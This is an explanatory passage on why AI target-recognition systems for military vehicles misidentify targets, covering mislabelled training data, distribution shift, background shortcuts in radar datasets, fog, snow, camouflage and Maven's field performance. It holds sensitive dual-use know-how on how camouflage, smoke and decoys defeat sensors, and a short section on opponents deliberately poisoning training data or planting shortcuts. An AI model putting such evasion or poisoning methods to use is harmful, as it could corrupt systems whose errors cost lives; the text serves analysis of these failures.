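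Suppose annotators label a random 20% of ambulances as military trucks. For a picture that clearly shows an ambulance, the formula gives 1 × 0.8 = 80% for "ambulance" and 20% for "military truck". The network is less confident than it should be, but its most probable answer is still right.

Now suppose annotators mislabel only ambulances photographed from above, because they can't see the markings on the sides, and that they get 60% of these wrong. For this view the formula gives 40% for "ambulance" and 60% for "military truck", so the network learns to label these ambulances as military trucks. If a tenth of the ambulance pictures are from above, only 6% of all ambulance labels are wrong. These errors do more harm than those in the first case, even though the error rate is less than a third as high.

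Scattered errors can also be harmful. Suppose a blurred picture has a 60% chance of showing an ambulance and a 40% chance of showing a military truck. If annotators mislabel 20% of ambulances as military trucks but label every truck correctly, the probability of the label "ambulance" is 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%, and that of "military truck" is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 52%. The errors make "military truck" the more likely label, even though the picture more likely shows an ambulance.

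### Why a test set can hide the fault

Test pictures usually come from the same labelled collection as the training pictures, so their labels contain the same errors. For example, a test set might have 1,000 ambulance pictures, 100 of them taken from above, with 60 of those 100 labelled as military trucks. A network that has learned the annotators' mistake and calls all 100 military trucks would match 60 of those labels, while a network that gets every picture right would match only 40.

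| | Network that learned the mistake | Network that is always right |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the recorded labels | 96% | 94% |
| Score on the true labels | 90% | 100% |

A developer who trusts the test would choose the network that misidentifies every ambulance seen from above.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) audited ten widely used collections of pictures, text and sound. Software flagged suspicious labels, and five online workers reviewed each flagged item selected for checking. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong, and they estimated an error rate of at least 3.3% across the ten collections. In ImageNet, a standard set of everyday pictures, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 labels, or about 6%. Experts who also examined a sample of unflagged pictures raised the estimate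 to nearly 20%, but in more than half of the errors they found among the unflagged pictures, the recorded label and another label both fitted.

Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 networks on ImageNet as a whole, but changed it drastically on the pictures that had a wrong label and an agreed correction. On these pictures, NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The larger networks had evidently learned some of the annotators' systematic errors, although Northcutt and colleagues did not establish how.

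Unlabelled objects also distort test scores. Penquitt and colleagues relabelled four collections of street scenes and everyday pictures, with at least 11 annotators judging each object. In KITTI, a street-scene collection for self-driving research, the number of labelled objects rose from 39,597 to 63,348. The researchers scored detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and combines finding an object, placing its box and naming it. One detector trained on the original KITTI labels scored 74.7 when tested on those labels and 26.7 on the new ones. Much of that drop reflects a change in the task, since the new labels cover areas that the original annotators had marked to be ignored. A more general detector scored 29.2 on the original labels and 39.4 on the new ones, probably because some of its "false positives" had been real objects without labels.

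In these collections, roughly 1–4% of objects in the original labels had the wrong name, which was much rarer than a missing box. This is only mildly reassuring for targeting, because annotators there have to distinguish between similar vehicles.

### Experiments on radar and aerial pictures

Fu and colleagues measured the harm wrong labels cause on MSTAR, the collection of ten mostly military vehicle types. They corrupted some of the labels on 2,747 training pictures and tested the networks on 2,425 others with correct labels. In one set of tests they replaced labels at random with any of the other nine types, and in the other only with similar types, for example swapping T-62 and T-72 tanks. The table compares ordinary training with four methods designed to tolerate wrong labels.

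| Accuracy | 20% random | 40% random | 20% lookalike | 40% lookalike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.4% | 77.9% | 94.5% | 76.9% |
| Co-teaching | 91.7% | 89.4% | 90.6% | 72.1% |
| DivideMix | 97.0% | 94.0% | 86.8% | 76.7% |
| Early-learning regularisation | 98.1% | 96.4% | 85.6% | 76.0% |
| Co-learning | 97.3% | 93.1% | 95.8% | 88.0% |

All four methods helped with random errors, but three did worse than ordinary training when 20% of labels were lookalike swaps. Co-teaching trains two networks, each of which selects the examples on which its own loss is smallest and passes them to the other for training. DivideMix also uses the loss to identify labels that are likely to be wrong, and early-learning regularisation keeps a network close to its early predictions. All three rely on wrong labels standing out, and a T-62 labelled as a T-72 doesn't stand out much. Co-learning did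 best on the swaps, perhaps because part of its training is self-supervised and doesn't use the labels.

Ordinary training did worse with random errors than the formula suggests. When 60% of the labels were random errors, 40% of each type's pictures still had the right label, and only about 7% had any particular wrong one. The right label was still the most common, yet accuracy fell to 54.9%. The formula assumes unlimited data, but Fu and colleagues had fewer than 300 training pictures per type. A network tends to learn the patterns behind the correct labels first and then memorise the wrong labels picture by picture.

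Wrong labels also add to the problem of missing data. Fu and colleagues trained networks on data in which 30% of the labels were randomly wrong, then tested them on individual BMP-2 and T-72 vehicles that had not been in the training set. Networks trained the ordinary way scored 58%, and those trained with DivideMix scored 59%. Fu and colleagues' own method, which also uses physical features of the strongest radar reflections, reached 82%.

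*Robust Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images amidst Label Noise* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared four kinds of labeling error on very small objects in aerial images. Removing labels from 60% of the objects, or adding false labels at the same rate, lowered mean average precision (mAP) by less than 2 points. Wrong class names and inaccurate bounding boxes lowered it much more. Shifting and resizing the boxes by up to 30% of their width and height cut mAP by nearly half.

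Geometry partly explains this. If a 12-pixel square box moves 30% of its width both sideways and down, the old and new boxes share only about a third of the area they cover together, and a detection usually counts as correct only if that share is at least half. The tests are not fully comparable, however, because the loose-box test disturbed every box while the others changed only a share of the labels.

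The mild effect of missing labels that Zhu and colleagues found may not carry over to real datasets, because they removed labels at random. Penquitt and colleagues found that real annotators mostly miss small, partly hidden or tightly packed objects. A network trained on such labels could learn to treat a half-hidden vehicle as background, a systematic error like the one with ambulances seen from above.

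### Wrong labels put there on purpose

An opponent may also corrupt training data deliberately, which security agencies call poisoning. Annotators' mistakes may be scattered, but an attacker can concentrate wrong labels on one kind of object or view and leave average accuracy almost unchanged. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the NSA wrote with the FBI and partner agencies, warns that third-party data may be inaccurate by accident or by design, and that the damage can spread from a model trained on that data to other models built on it.

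The guidance recommends checking data before using them, recording where they came from and signing them digitally so that later changes are detectable. A digital signature can't prove that the labels were right when the data were signed.

### Finding and correcting bad labels

The simplest check is to have several people label the same picture and take a majority vote, which reduces scattered errors but makes shared ones more common. If each of five annotators independently mislabels 20% of ambulances, the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. For the view from above, where each is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 68% of the time.

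A more refined approach gives more weight to reliable annotators. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025), a project on Indian traffic, estimated how well each annotator recognised each vehicle type, partly from their answers on pictures with known labels. This can correct for one annotator who confuses two types of truck, but if every annotator confuses them, it can help only if the pictures with known labels include the difficult cases and are labelled correctly.

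Software can narrow the search by comparing each label with the prediction of a network that did not train on that picture. Northcutt and colleagues' method, confident learning, ranks labels by the network's probability for the recorded label minus its highest probability for any other. When the errors are scattered, the network gives ambulances 80% for "ambulance" and 20% for "military truck", so the wrong label "military truck" scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 and the method flags it. For ambulances seen from above, the network has learned to give 40% and 60%. The wrong label now scores +0.2 and passes, while the correct one scores −0.2 and looks suspicious. Automatic correction would then replace the remaining correct labels with wrong ones.

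Penquitt and colleagues tested such tools on real labeling errors. A simple baseline, which ranked the detections that matched no label by the detector's confidence, performed best. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, 38% of the items it flagged were real errors, and it found 51% of all the errors. Three dedicated tools did worse, although such methods had performed well on artificial errors. Checking every unmatched detection would have found 98% of the errors, but only about 2 in 100 checks would have found one.

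Developers can also change the loss instead of correcting the labels. Cross-entropy gives a label that the network considers 1% likely a loss of 4.6, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a few wrong labels can strongly affect the weights. In *A Robust Learning Framework for Deep-Learning-Based Radar Target Detection*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead used 1 − *p*, which never exceeds 1, where *p* is the network's score for the recorded label. They proved that, under certain conditions, a network trained this way on partly wrong labels can match the best one trained on correct labels. For this to hold when errors depend only on the true type, the right label must be more common than any single wrong one.

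In tests on radar echoes from a buoy at sea, the method performed better than ordinary training as long as fewer than half the labels were wrong. The proof does not cover ambulances seen from above, because they are labeled "military truck" more often than "ambulance".

When annotators make the same mistake, it can be found only by checking their labels against evidence they did not have, such as a photograph of the same vehicle taken from the ground. The vehicles in MSTAR are known down to their serial numbers, but few enemy vehicles filmed in wartime can be identified so exactly.

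## Unrepresentative data: when the battlefield differs from the training pictures

A network can misidentify vehicles even if every training picture is labeled correctly, because the battlefield may look different from those pictures. Researchers call this difference distribution shift. It takes three basic forms, which need different remedies.

### Three forms of distribution shift

The formulas below follow Hodge and colleagues. In them, *x* is a picture, *y* is its correct label, *p* is a probability in the training data, and *q* is a probability when the system is in use.

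In covariate shift, the pictures change but the right answer for any given picture does not:

*q*(*x*) ≠ *p*(*x*), while *q*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y* | *x*)

Covariate shift occurs when the images a system receives in the field differ from its training images, even though the correct label for any given image stays the same. For example, a network trained on summer footage has had few pictures of a T-72 in snow. A loose camera mount, thicker fog than the designers planned for, or a move to another country can also cause this shift.

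In label shift, the mix of classes changes while each class looks the same as before:

*q*(*y*) ≠ *p*(*y*), while *q*(*x* | *y*) = *p*(*x* | *y*)

The imaginary road where 1% of vehicles were military, against 50% in the test set, is an example of label shift. The shift lowered precision there, and it also makes confidence scores wrong. Suppose a network trained on the half-and-half mix gives a vehicle a 90% probability of being military, which is odds of 9 to 1. On the road, civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by 99 to 1, so the odds fall to 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. Developers can make this correction without retraining if they know the new mix, but in a war they rarely will.

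In concept shift, the same picture calls for a different answer:

*q*(*y* | *x*) ≠ *p*(*y* | *x*), while *q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)

Suppose an army starts moving troops in ordinary white delivery vans. The vans look as they always did, but some of them are now military. A change of uniform can have a similar effect if civilians start wearing the surplus jackets, and Colijn and Podar add that legal definitions can change as well. Software that looks for unusual inputs can't notice a pure concept shift, because nothing about the pictures is unusual. (If soldiers bolt a cage onto a tank, the picture changes too, so covariate shift comes into it.)

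### Correcting for a different mix

Suppose a detector finds 95% of vehicles in the open but only 40% of those hidden under trees or nets. In the test set, 5% of vehicles are hidden, so the detector finds 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 92% of all vehicles. At the front, 70% are hidden, so it finds only 0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 40%, or 56.5%, even though its detection rates for open and hidden vehicles haven't changed.

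Anyone who knows the new mix can calculate the second figure from the old test results. The method, importance weighting, multiplies the result for each example by the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in the existing data:

*w*(*x*, *y*) = *q*(*x*, *y*) / *p*(*x*, *y*)

Here a hidden vehicle gets a weight of 0.70 / 0.05 = 14, and a vehicle in the open gets 0.30 / 0.95, or about 0.32. Developers can use the same weights in training, so that an error on a hidden vehicle counts 14 times as much as usual. The average weighted loss on the training data then equals the average loss in use, because multiplying *p* by *q*/*p* gives *q*.

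This weighting fails when *p* is zero, meaning the test set contains no hidden vehicles. Their weight would be 0.70 divided by zero, and there would be no results to multiply by it. The weighted sum then covers only the vehicles in the open and gives a miss rate of 0.30 × 5%, or 1.5%, when the true rate is 43.5%.

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that importance weighting gives the right expected loss if the training data cover everything that can occur in use, even if they also cover much else. If some cases can occur in use but not in training, the weighted loss is always too low because it leaves out the losses on those cases.

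If only five of every hundred vehicles in the training data are hidden, the data are unrepresentative of the front, and weighting can help. If none are hidden, the data are missing and someone has to collect them. Fang and colleagues' method therefore takes a small labelled sample from the place of use, picks out the examples unlike anything in the training data, and adds them directly to the training set.

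In practice the line is less sharp. If 20 of 10,000 training pictures show hidden vehicles and each gets a weight of 350, those 20 pictures make up 70% of what the network learns from. Any oddity in them, such as the same clump of trees, then strongly affects what it learns. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) warns that a predictor can become overly sensitive even to a single example. The weights are also hard to estimate for pictures, because pictures consist of thousands of numbers and almost never repeat exactly. *Mandoline* (2021) discusses this difficulty for test results. Fang and colleagues note that the usual statistical tests can detect a shift but are poor at showing whether part of it lies outside the training data altogether.

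### The Air Force missile test

The best-known military example, a test of an experimental target recognition program, became public in December 2021 (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2021). According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, said that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but that its confidence was 90%. He attributed the errors to the training data rather than the algorithm.

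If the 90% is an average confidence score, the program was overconfident by 65 percentage points, far more than the 4–10 points typical of networks on familiar data. Assuming the training data contained no overhead views, this is also a case of missing data in the strict sense, because reweighting the oblique pictures could not have supplied any.

The public account doesn't give the number of pictures, the type of either sensor, the program's score under the original conditions or what the 25% measures. The program may have missed three out of four missiles, or three out of four of its detections may not have been missiles, which would be a different danger. A program that had learned to detect only one missile per picture would also score 25% if it found one in each picture of four missiles.

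The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test can't show which change lowered the program's accuracy. A later retelling in Air Force Times gives the program's score as 25% "in real conditions", but Defense One described only a test.

Controlled experiments suggest that the angle is a likely cause. *ATRNet-STAR*, the collection of radar pictures of 40 civilian vehicle types, includes tests that each change one condition. The table gives the accuracy of the best of ten networks on each test. Random guessing would score 2.5%.

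| Change between training and test pictures | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 96.4% |
| Different radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| Different polarisation (orientation of the radar waves) | 84.6% |
| Radar looks down at 30° instead of 15° | 63.2% |
| Radar looks down at 45° instead of 15° | 45.1% |
| Radar looks down at 60° instead of 15° | 21.3% |
| Vehicle turned to directions absent from training | 29.0% |
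| Cluttered scenes instead of open ground | 33.6% |

Part of the drop from the first row to the others comes from smaller training sets, which had 18,000–28,000 pictures instead of 68,000. That doesn't explain why a new frequency band caused such a small drop and a new angle such a large one. Still, the Air Force sensors may both have been cameras, or one a radar and the other a camera, and switching from radar to camera would be a far bigger change than switching bands.

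### Recognising vehicles by the ground around them

The last row of the table points to a different problem. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. Suppose every tank in a collection stands on wet grass and every truck on dry soil. A network might learn to add 2 points to the raw score for "tank" if the shape looks like a tank and 3 points if the ground looks like wet grass, and to subtract the same amounts for a truck's shape and for dry soil. If the score for "truck" stays at zero, softmax gives these results:

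| Picture | Raw score for "tank" | Probability of "tank" |
|---|---|---|
| Tank on wet grass | 2 + 3 = 5 | 99% |
| Truck on dry soil | −2 − 3 = −5 | 1% |
| Tank on dry soil | 2 − 3 = −1 | 27% |
| Truck on wet grass | −2 + 3 = 1 | 73% |

A test set from the same collection contains only pictures of tanks on wet grass and of dry soil without tanks, so the network scores 100%. On the battlefield, it misses tanks on dry soil and mistakes any farmer's truck parked on wet grass for a tank.

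In the radar collection MSTAR, the ground can serve as a shortcut for recognising vehicles. The vehicles stand in the centre of each picture on flat grassland, and most of the public pictures come from one location. In the standard test, networks trained on pictures taken at a depression angle of 17° score about 99% on pictures taken at 15°. According to Shaya, Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored highly because the ground was the same in the training and test pictures.

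Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much the ground contributes. They divided each picture into the vehicle (V), its radar shadow (S) and the ground around them (G), and used the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among the players. Let *v* be the network's raw score for the correct type when only certain regions are visible and faint noise replaces the rest. The ground's share is then

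φ(G) = ⅓[*v*(G) − *v*(none)] + ⅙[*v*(GV) − *v*(V)] + ⅙[*v*(GS) − *v*(S)] + ⅓[*v*(GVS) − *v*(VS)].

Each bracket is the amount the ground adds to the score of what is already visible. Suppose the score is 0 with nothing visible, 3 for the ground alone, 4 for the vehicle alone and 1 for the shadow alone. It is 8 for ground and vehicle, 4 for ground and shadow, 6 for vehicle and shadow, and 10 for the whole picture. The ground's value is then 1 + 0.67 + 0.5 + 1.33 = 3.5, or 35% of the total.

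Across eight real networks, the ground's share ranged from 27% to 50%, and in four of them it exceeded the vehicle's. A developer choosing by test accuracy would have picked the network that scored 98.2%, which was also the one that relied most on the ground, at 50% against 27% for the vehicle.

Li and colleagues traced part of the effect to brightness. The ratio of vehicle brightness to ground brightness differs between vehicle types, but for each type it is similar in the training and test pictures. All the scenes are grassland, but the height, density and moisture of the plants affect how strongly the ground reflects radar. When the researchers randomly varied the ground's brightness so that the ratio no longer indicated the vehicle type, the networks relied less on the ground, though the larger ones still used its texture.

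In 2026 experiments, Shaya removed the vehicle by blacking out the central 96 × 96 pixels of each 128 × 128 picture in both training and testing, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A modern network still named the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With only the central 64 × 64 pixels visible, the score was 98.5%. The vehicle is therefore enough to identify the type, but the network can usually identify it from the surrounding ground alone.

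*ATRNet-STAR* includes five kinds of scene, which were meant to make it harder for a network to identify a vehicle by its background. But when training and test pictures came from the same mixture of scenes, a network scored 63.3% with the vehicle removed. Shaya then trained networks on pictures of sandstone and bare soil scenes and tested them on pictures of factories, city streets and woods.

| What the network was shown | New pictures of the training scenes | New scenes |
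|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Surroundings only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Hiding the surroundings raised accuracy in the new scenes by 8 points, so there the background was misleading the network. But 30.8% is still a dreadful score, and the shortcut can't account for all of the fall. Buildings hide parts of vehicles from the radar, and reflections from nearby trees overlap with them, so the vehicles themselves look different. (The "vehicle only" pictures also kept some ground, because the visible square had about three times the area of a typical vehicle's box.)

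*Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) reports a model, trained on eight of the MSTAR vehicle types, that made little use of the ground in the pictures. The researchers then replaced a single feature of the training pictures with one tied to the vehicle type. A model trained on these pictures scored 99.3% on test pictures altered in the same way but 92.68% on the originals, so its error rate was about ten times as high without the added clue. When the researchers instead added noise to the whole background in a pattern that depended on the vehicle type, the model relied heavily on that pattern, and its accuracy on the originals again dropped significantly. An opponent able to tamper with training data could plant a shortcut like this without changing any labels.

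### The tank story

People usually explain shortcuts with a different story, in which the US Army trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks among trees. The network passed a test on photographs that the researchers had held back, but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

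*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of the tank story going back to 1992 and concludes that it probably never happened. No version leads to an original report, and the versions contradict each other on nearly every detail. For example, they disagree about whether the network was detecting sunshine, the angle of the shadows, or a difference in how two rolls of film were developed.

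In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and a colleague built a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin remembered suggesting at a meeting around that time that a network trained on photographs with and without tanks had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. The essay suggests that his comment, about this system or a similar one, may have been repeated until people took it as fact. That is plausible, but nobody has confirmed that the talk Fredkin heard was about Kanal's work.

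The essay also argues that shortcuts are a less serious problem than the story implies. Developers now routinely vary the brightness of training pictures, start from networks already trained on a million varied photographs, and check which parts of a picture influence the answer. Such checks do reveal shortcuts. According to Shaya, researchers who ran one on MSTAR in 2018 found that their network, which was 97.6% accurate, relied on the ground for six of the ten types.

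The MSTAR results make the other two precautions look weaker. Shaya's main network had first been trained on ordinary photographs, but it still used the ground. Changing the brightness didn't stop Li and colleagues' larger networks from using texture. MSTAR is a better example than the tanks because its pictures are public and anyone can repeat the experiment.

### Change over the course of a war

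Training data that matches the battlefield early in a war may not match it months later. Colijn and Podar point out that the environment drifts further from the training data the longer a conflict lasts, and they call the resulting loss of accuracy "degradation."

Some of the drift comes from enemy camouflage. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because they are all camouflaged. He thinks it suits large offensives, in which vehicles move in the open. His figure is one manufacturer's estimate, with no published data to support it. For the hypothetical detector above, recall would fall below half once about 82% of vehicles were hidden.

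Successful strikes also increase the share of vehicles that are hidden, even if the enemy does nothing. Suppose 950 of 1,000 enemy vehicles are in the open and 50 are hidden, and the army destroys everything the detector finds. That leaves about 48 vehicles in the open and 30 hidden, raising the hidden share from 5% to 39%. On a second pass the detector finds only 74% of the remaining vehicles, and on a third 46%. Real armies bring in replacements and move around, which slows the effect, but the surviving vehicles will tend to be those the detector is bad at finding.

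Retraining on recent footage may not fix this if the footage comes from the system's own detections. In the first pass, the detector found about 903 vehicles in the open and 20 hidden ones, so hidden vehicles make up 2% of the new examples, although they were 5% of the vehicles on the ground. Annotators would have to search the footage for the vehicles the detector missed.

*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes failures caused by data as both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. That seems right for a new weapon or an unfamiliar landscape, but it is too pessimistic when only the mix of known conditions changes. A commander who has separate test results for open and hidden vehicles can work out roughly what to expect as the share of hidden vehicles changes.

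Concept shift is harder to handle because it makes correct labels outdated. Suppose the training data contain 2,000 pictures of white vans, all correctly labelled civilian, and the army adds 200 recent ones from a stretch of the front where every white van now carries troops. The network learns to give a white van a 9% probability of being military (200 out of 2,200), which is far too low for that stretch of the front. Developers could delete the old pictures, but the network would then label every white van as military, including civilian vans in the next town.

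## Smoke, weather, camouflage and decoys

Smoke, weather and camouflage change the image a targeting system receives, whereas moving troops in white vans doesn't change what a van looks like. They can cause errors by removing information, by making the image unlike the training data, or by adding a false cue. More training data alone can correct only the second kind of error.

### Lost information, unfamiliar pictures and false cues

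Fog scatters light on its way to the camera, so an object's contrast with its background falls with distance. The standard approximation is

*C*(*d*) = *C*(0) × exp(−3.91 *d* / *V*)

where *C* is contrast, *d* is distance and *V* is the visibility, meaning the distance at which only 2% of the contrast is left. Suppose the visibility is 500 metres. On a clear day a dark truck differs from the pale field behind it by 100 of the camera's 256 brightness levels, and its cab differs from its canvas cover by 20.

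| Distance in the fog | Contrast left | Truck against field | Cab against canvas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 m | 14% | 14 levels | 3 levels |
| 500 m | 2% | 2 levels | 0.4 levels |

At 250 metres the picture still shows the truck's outline and cab, but they are much paler. A network trained on clear-weather pictures may fail here because its training data included none this pale, and adding foggy pictures would help. At 500 metres the difference between cab and canvas is smaller than one brightness level, so the camera doesn't reliably record it, and training can't restore the missing detail.

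When information is lost, different objects produce the same picture. Suppose that of every 100 dark blurs of a certain size, 60 are trucks and 40 are tanks. The best possible system calls every blur a truck and is right 60% of the time. More training data might teach it to report 60% confidence in that answer, which is useful to an operator, but no amount of data would make it right more often.

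A false cue is a feature of one thing that appears on or near another. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives two imagined military examples: a headlight's reflection that a camera misinterprets on a foggy morning, and a cluster of radiators that an infrared system mistakes for people. It also describes a real experiment in which researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and the software identified the apple as an iPod. Training on labelled examples of false cues helps if the sensor records some difference between the false cue and the real thing. Otherwise, the information needed to tell them apart is lost, as in the other cases of lost information.

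Netting can mislead a targeting system in three ways. A net over a truck hides its wheels and gives it an unfamiliar texture. If every netted vehicle in the training data was military, the system may also mistake a farmer's netted trailer for a military vehicle.

### What each sensor records

An ordinary camera records reflected light, a thermal infrared camera records the heat that surfaces give off, and a radar sends out radio waves and records the echoes. How well each sensor works when there are particles in the air depends largely on wavelength, because particles much smaller than the wavelength scatter very little of the radiation. Visible light has a wavelength of about 0.5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), thermal cameras mostly use about 10 micrometres, and many imaging radars use about 3 centimetres.

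Many smoke particles are smaller than a micrometre, so a thermal camera can often see through thin smoke that blocks the view of an ordinary camera. Fog droplets are commonly 10 micrometres across or more and can block the view of both. The table gives typical effects, but these can vary greatly with the thickness, wetness and material of whatever is in the way.

| | Ordinary camera | Thermal camera | Radar |
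|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke and dust | Hide the object or lower its contrast | Often less harmful, but thick dust and some military smokes block heat too | Little effect |
| Fog | Lowers contrast with distance | Also lowers contrast, sometimes as badly | Little effect |
| Snow | Changes the background and covers parts of the object | Changes the background temperature and can cover warm parts | Dry snow has little effect, wet snow more |
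| Foliage | Hides parts and breaks up the outline | Hides some of the heat | Scatters short waves and adds echoes of its own |
| Netting | Hides parts and changes the texture | Can blur or hide heat patterns | Depends on the material |
| Heat-reducing covers | Change the texture | Lower the contrast with the background | Depends on the material |
| Decoys | Imitate the shape | Imitate the target only if their heat pattern matches | Imitate the target only if their echoes match |

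Thermal images have problems even without camouflage. Liao and Yin (2026), in *CCDNet*, a paper on finding small objects in infrared images, note that these images usually have lower resolution and more noise than ordinary ones. Small targets tend to be faint and blurred, with little texture, so they blend into the background, and other objects that resemble them cause false alarms.

### Fog, snow and Maven's accuracy

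In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich added artificial fog of five strengths to the everyday pictures in ImageNet's test set. ResNet-50, a widely used network, misidentified about 24% of the clean pictures, about 54% of the foggy ones and about two thirds of those with artificial snow. Fog and snow hide detail, but the network had also been trained only on clear pictures, so the test can't show how much of the increase in errors came from lost detail and how much from unfamiliarity.

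Military figures are vaguer. According to Military Times, Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate falls below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. DailyAI's *Modern battlefields have become a breeding ground for experimental AI weaponry*, which reports the figures third-hand, describes them as rates for correctly identifying a tank and says the lowest one applies to snow. If that is right, they are closer to recall than to precision.

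Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter who wrote the 2026 book on Maven, told The Wire China that algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. A review of the book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), gives their earlier success rate in Afghanistan as 70%.

In Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms could not recognise tanks or pick out objects in snow, and their detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. American officers gathered more satellite pictures, including some of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes the officers calling companies such as Microsoft and demanding better algorithms overnight. The scores then slowly began to recover.

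That recovery is good evidence that much of the trouble came from the algorithms' unfamiliarity with snow. If the snow had only hidden the tanks, retraining on pictures of snow would not have helped. But Manson gives no score for the retrained algorithms, so the snow may also have hidden some detail. The tanks were also new to the algorithms, and that gap in the training data would have caused problems in June too. Wrecks caused a related problem. The algorithms couldn't distinguish a tank that had lost its turret from an intact one, so they couldn't assess the damage from a strike.

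Some of the American military's algorithms work on video from boats with a single camera, and Manson says that even a drop of spray on the lens can interfere with tracking. This is closer to pure loss of information, so a second lens would help more than another thousand training pictures of ships. Manson also says that US attempts to put target recognition on board drones have gone badly, although the algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer.

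Targeting systems also detect targets that are not there. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven's early algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses in Somalia, and trees as people in Afghanistan. Long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still made ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. Over an area of 50 kilometres by 50, that would be 25,000 false detections. One analyst would need 500 hours to check them at 72 seconds each, the time per decision calculated earlier for a busy targeting cell. If the same area held 500 real military vehicles and Maven found every one, its precision would still be only 2%. People clearly discarded most of Maven's detections, since the 18th Airborne Corps never passed more than 267 possible targets to Ukraine in one day, according to Kraus.

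Manson says that the Maven team struggled to compare its algorithms with human analysts, partly because it had no baseline for how well people did, and that its members considered the comparison unfair because algorithms can search areas far too large for people. A system that finds 60% of the tanks in a whole province may be more useful than an analyst who finds 84% of those in one valley. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) argues that there is no evidence that such systems have made strikes more accurate.

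### Training a detector on artificial camouflage

Armies rarely publish labelled pictures of their camouflaged vehicles, so one option is to create them. TNO, a Dutch research organisation that works for the defence ministry, tested this in September 2026. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) started with 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles, 24 for each of 15 types. They used these to further train a detector already trained on large public image collections.

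They then tested it on real photographs from the web. Camouflaged examples were available for only seven of the vehicle types, including the Leopard 2 and T-90 tanks. Of the 303 camouflaged examples, 93 showed vehicles under foliage, 141 under netting and 69 under multi-spectral camouflage, which is designed to work against several kinds of sensor at once. Another 190 photographs showed the same seven types without camouflage.

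The detector's mean average precision (mAP) was 86.6 on the uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on the camouflaged ones. Nearly all the pictures were close-ups taken from the ground, and the vehicles were generally easy to see. They were hard to identify because six of the seven types have the same basic parts, such as a turret and a barrel, and camouflage covers the details that distinguish them.

The researchers next used two image-editing models, Qwen and Flux, to add camouflage to the training photographs. They gave the models written instructions, such as covering the vehicle with branches, and kept the original label for each edited picture. For comparison, they made a crude version by laying black bars across the photographs. In the table, edited pictures make up a quarter of the training data except in the last row, where they make up half. Each score is the average of three training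 runs.

| Added to the training data | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| Black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| Flux camouflage | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| Qwen camouflage | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen camouflage | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
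| Fine-tuned Qwen camouflage (half) | 85.6 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

Training on Qwen's camouflage images recovered 13.1 of the 29.8 points lost to real camouflage, without lowering the score on uncamouflaged vehicles. Black bars recovered 5.8 points even though they look nothing like a net, presumably because they forced the detector to identify vehicles from the parts still visible. Realism mattered most for foliage, where Qwen's images added 20.1 points and the bars only 4.5. Combining the two gave a score of 69.9, the same as Qwen's images alone.

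The experiment doesn't show what accounts for the remaining gap of 16.7 points. Some of it may be unfamiliarity that better imitations would remove, and some may be information that the branches hide. Training a detector on many pictures of real camouflaged vehicles would help separate the two, but few such pictures exist, which was the reason for the experiment.

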